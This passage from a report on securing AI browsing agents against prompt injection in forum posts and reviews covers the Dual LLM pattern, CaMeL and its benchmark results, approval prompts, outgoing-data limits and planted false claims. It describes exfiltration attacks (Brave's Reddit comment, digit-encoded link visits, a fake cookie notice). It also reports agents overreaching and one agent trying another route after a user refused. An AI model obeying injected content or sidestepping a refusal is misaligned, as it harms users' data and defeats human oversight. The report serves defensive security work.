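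Signed-out browsing most obviously fails when the user signs in halfway through a task, perhaps to see a price. Profile synchronisation can also copy saved passwords into the new profile. On an office computer, some internal pages may open without a login because the company trusts its network. A browser profile doesn't protect local files from an agent that can access them, such as the Browser Use agent that sent a system file to Shapira and colleagues' server. A separate machine or a sandbox (a restricted environment for running software) is safer for such agents.

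### A reading model without tools

When an agent needs both its accounts and the forum's advice, it can use two models. One reads the posts but has no tools, and the other has the tools but never sees the posts. Willison proposed this arrangement in 2023 as the Dual LLM pattern.

The safest way to connect the two models is a form with fixed fields. For the headphone comparison, it could have three:

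- the product, chosen from the ten models on the user's list
- the reviewer's verdict, which is positive, mixed or negative
- the battery life in hours, as a whole number from 1 to 100

The harness discards any answer that doesn't fit. The form allows 10 × 3 × 100 = 3,000 different answers, so an attacker who completely controls the reading model can pass on at most

log₂ 3,000 ≈ 11.6 bits

per form. That is less than two characters of ordinary text, far too little for an instruction to open Gmail. The comment may still take over the reading model, but that model can't do anything except fill in the form wrongly.

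The form also discards most of what makes posts valuable. A story about how the headphones sound on a long flight doesn't fit into three fields, and the designer has to predict which details will matter. An "other comments" field would help, but free text could carry an instruction from the post to the acting model.

Free text can also leak data, even if the model that takes actions never reads it. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives the example of an agent that answers an email. Its reading model can see both the email and some private notes. Instructions in the email make this model quote the notes in its suggested reply. The agent's fixed plan then sends the reply, which leaks the notes without the attacker adding a tool call. To prevent this, the harness has to track where each piece of information came from and who may receive it.

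### CaMeL and its later tests

CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which Debenedetti and others published in 2025, adds that tracking to the Dual LLM pattern. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes how it works:

1. A planning model receives the user's request, but none of the untrusted content, and writes the whole task as a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. Ordinary software runs the program. When a step needs information from untrusted text, a reading model without tools extracts it.
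3. The software labels each extracted value with where it came from and who may read it.
4. Before every tool call, a security policy checks the labels and allows or denies the call.

If a user asked for a summary of a Reddit thread under this design, the program would contain no step that opens Gmail, and a comment couldn't add one. If the program did send an email and the reading model had put private notes in it, the policy could block the email because the notes' labels show that the recipient isn't allowed to read them.

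Commenting on Brave's attack, Willison called CaMeL a personal favourite among credible approaches, but doubted that anyone could build a safe agentic browser extension.

CaMeL did well on AgentDojo, a widely used test with simulated email, banking, travel and workplace chat. According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), it was much more secure than several simpler defences and cost comparatively little usefulness. Later tests confirm the security but show a much higher cost. Ma and colleagues ran it with five models on three parts of AgentDojo, using attacks that a model had adapted to the defence:

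| Model | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, CaMeL | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.7% | 26.3% | 52.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 77.2% | 52.6% | 8.7% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.2% | 28.1% | 34.7% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 89.5% | 38.6% | 16.5% | 0.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.2% | 40.4% | 1.8% | 0.5% |

CaMeL removed a serious weakness for GPT-4o-mini, but for Claude Haiku 4.5 it reduced task completion by 30 percentage points and the attack success rate by only 1.3 points. That tradeoff is hard to justify for an agent with little to steal. It can still be worthwhile if one successful attack would be a disaster, because CaMeL limits what a successful injection can do, while the model's own resistance could fail against a new wording.

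These defences make an agent less useful largely because it has to plan before reading outside content. "Find the best headphones on this thread and check whether the shop has them" is easy to plan in advance, but "fix whatever is wrong with my order" isn't. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentDyn* that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan along the way. All 60 of the tasks they wrote require this, and each includes at least one legitimate instruction in outside content that the agent needs, such as a request to log in before checkout. Agents using CaMeL or other defences that rely on an initial plan completed far fewer of these tasks.

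The policy checks are also essential. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that when CaMeL was rerun without them, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded with the model MiMo-v2.5. In two other trials, the user had asked the agent to follow a file's instructions precisely, and the planning model wrote a program that would carry out whatever the file requested, which let the attacker use the tools again. With the checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks.

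Agents that click on a screen are harder still to protect this way. The planning model can't see the page, so it has to write branches for everything that might appear there. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system. Its plans had about 40 branches on average, compared with about four for AgentDojo tasks, and the system used 1.88 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 and one attempt per task, it completed 28% of the tasks that the unprotected agent had solved. Counting the best of five attempts raised this to 57%.

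An attacker could still influence which branch of its plan the agent took. A plan might include closing a cookie notice if one appears, so Foerster and colleagues made an advertisement that looked like a cookie notice and led to a malicious site. The agent clicked on it without departing from its plan. Their version had no policy checks, because a policy can't be used to distinguish closing a notice from opening an attacker's page based on a click's coordinates.

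### Asking before sending

Asking the user for confirmation just before the agent sends, posts or buys anything would have stopped Brave's attack at the final reply. Chaikin and Sahib recommend asking before every email, whatever the user approved earlier. Similarly, according to Anthropic's permissions guide for Claude in Chrome, Claude needs explicit permission in every mode to enter potentially sensitive information on a website or grant an authorisation. The guide also prohibits Claude from completing instructions in emails or web content, but that rule is harder to enforce because Claude must first recognise the instruction.

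Blocking interrupts users, which makes them less careful. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of incidents involving agents and files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent approve its own actions, and in 31 the approval request didn't make clear what the action would do.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested how well ordinary users judge these requests. The 113 participants, none of them software professionals, supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group reviewed each action separately, another relied on an automatic reviewer, and a third set standing rules to allow, ask about or never permit four kinds of action, such as spending money.

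The group with standing rules did worst. Its members chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them later. They let 148 unrequested actions through, about 60% of the total, and had personally approved 133 of those. The group asked to approve each action blocked 20 percentage points more but still let about 40% through. Yan used a simulation, so people might be more careful with their own money. But the agent in the study overreached by itself, while an attacker can word a request to look like part of the task.

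Refusing a request doesn't always stop the agent either. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, describes an interviewee who refused several requests and then watched the agent try another way.

Better approval requests would help. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that many products show only a raw command or a question such as "Allow this action?" Before the last step of Brave's attack, a useful request would have shown that the agent was about to post the user's email address and a login code in a public Reddit reply. Few people who had asked for a summary would approve that. A company should ask for approval only before actions that send data or are hard to undo, and let the agent scroll and search without asking.

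Users can also reduce the risk by leaving fewer decisions to the agent. Ma and colleagues found that fixed attacks on an unprotected GPT-4o-mini agent succeeded 87.5% of the time when the user let outside content determine the action, as in "do everything on my to-do list", and 43.3% of the time when the request specified the action and its details. "List the three most common complaints in this thread" is therefore a safer request than "do what this thread recommends".

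### Limits on outgoing data

An agent that can read email but can't send anything out is much less useful to a data thief. But blocking replies and messages isn't enough, because data can also leave inside a web address, as in Trail of Bits' test of Comet. Willison notes that loading an image or giving the user a link to click can also leak data.

In its travel assistant example, Meta suggests that the agent open only URLs returned by trusted sources, never ones it has composed itself. This would have stopped the leak in that test, but it also prevents some ordinary work, because agents often compose URLs to search a site or go to the next page of results.

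A rule that bars an agent from composing web addresses must also bar it from opening links in user posts. Suppose a comment contains ten links to an attacker's site, numbered 0 to 9. The agent can leak a six-digit login code in six visits by opening the link that matches each digit, without composing any addresses.

Any permitted channel can also carry stolen data. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of a sandbox that allows email, where a planted instruction can still make the agent send private information in an ordinary-looking message. CaMeL's labels help here because the policy can then depend on where the data came from as well as which tool the agent is using. Limits on outgoing data also don't prevent actions that do harm without sending data out, such as approving access, as Hossen's agents did.

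### Claims that pass every check

All of these methods would let through the Reddit comment about the 90-hour battery. A signed-out agent can read it and repeat it. The reading model can enter 90 in its form. CaMeL's policy lets information from the thread reach the user, because the user asked for it. The agent sends nothing out of the browser except its answer, so it has nothing to confirm. Meta says the Rule of Two doesn't cover misinformation in an agent's response, which it calls a lower-consequence outcome. That description is fair when the user is choosing headphones, but a false answer could seriously harm someone deciding whether to inject a peptide.

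*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) gives an example from TACIT, a system that also controls where information may flow. A user asked the agent to book one hotel, but an attacker had planted a recommendation for another in the reviews. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted the reviews, including the planted recommendation. AgentDojo counted this as a successful attack. The paper attributes that result to how the test detects success, since the policy allows public reviews to reach the user.

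*The LLMbda Calculus* reports that one of the two successful injections in CaMeL's original evaluation was a similar case, and treats such cases as a limit of defences that track information. In Ma and colleagues' test, the few attacks that succeeded against CaMeL were also all in the travel tasks, so some may have been of this kind.

To guard against planted claims, the agent should check a fact like battery life against a source that the commenter couldn't have written, such as the manufacturer's specifications or a laboratory test. Several posts that agree aren't enough, because one marketer can run several accounts, and a news article that quotes the post isn't independent either. Checking this way takes extra searches and will sometimes exclude a true observation that only users have made.

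Opinions often have no independent source, and in those cases the answer should show where each claim came from. "One Reddit commenter says" is very different from "locals consistently recommend". The harness should attach the source to each claim when it retrieves the text. If the writing model adds sources at the end, it can get them wrong, as OmniThink did when it cited real restaurants' websites for praise of the invented Sol Azteca. CaMeL already labels each value with its source, so a developer could show that label to the user. A correct label won't stop people from believing a false comment, but they can see from it how little evidence there is.

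### Block, read with limits, or allow

The table below applies to forums, comments and reviews. A company whose agent fits several rows should use the strictest one. If the agent needs a page that contains reviews, such as a shop's checkout, "block" means hiding the reviews from the acting model.

| Agent and task | Privileges | User posts | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research agent, everyday questions | No accounts or private files | Allow | Show the source of each claim, and check facts outside UGC |
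| Research agent, health, legal or financial questions | No accounts or private files | Read with limits | Use posts only to find things to check, and base no recommendation on them alone |
| Research agent that also uses company documents | Private files | Read with limits | Do the web research in a separate session without the files, and pass on only the result |
| Browsing agent that compares products | Signed out, separate profile, no local files | Read with limits | Allow only listed sites, and leave purchases to a new session |
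| Browsing agent that answers customers on a forum | One account that can only post there | Read with limits | Keep customer records out of the session, and have a person approve each reply |
| Browsing agent that buys or books | Signed in to the shop, possibly with a saved card | Block | Have the user check the item, price and recipient before payment |
| Browsing agent with email, banking or administrator access | Signed in to sensitive accounts | Block | If the task needs posts, use a reading model without tools that returns fixed fields |
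| Any agent whose accounts or outgoing channels nobody has listed | Unknown | Block | Review after somebody has listed them |
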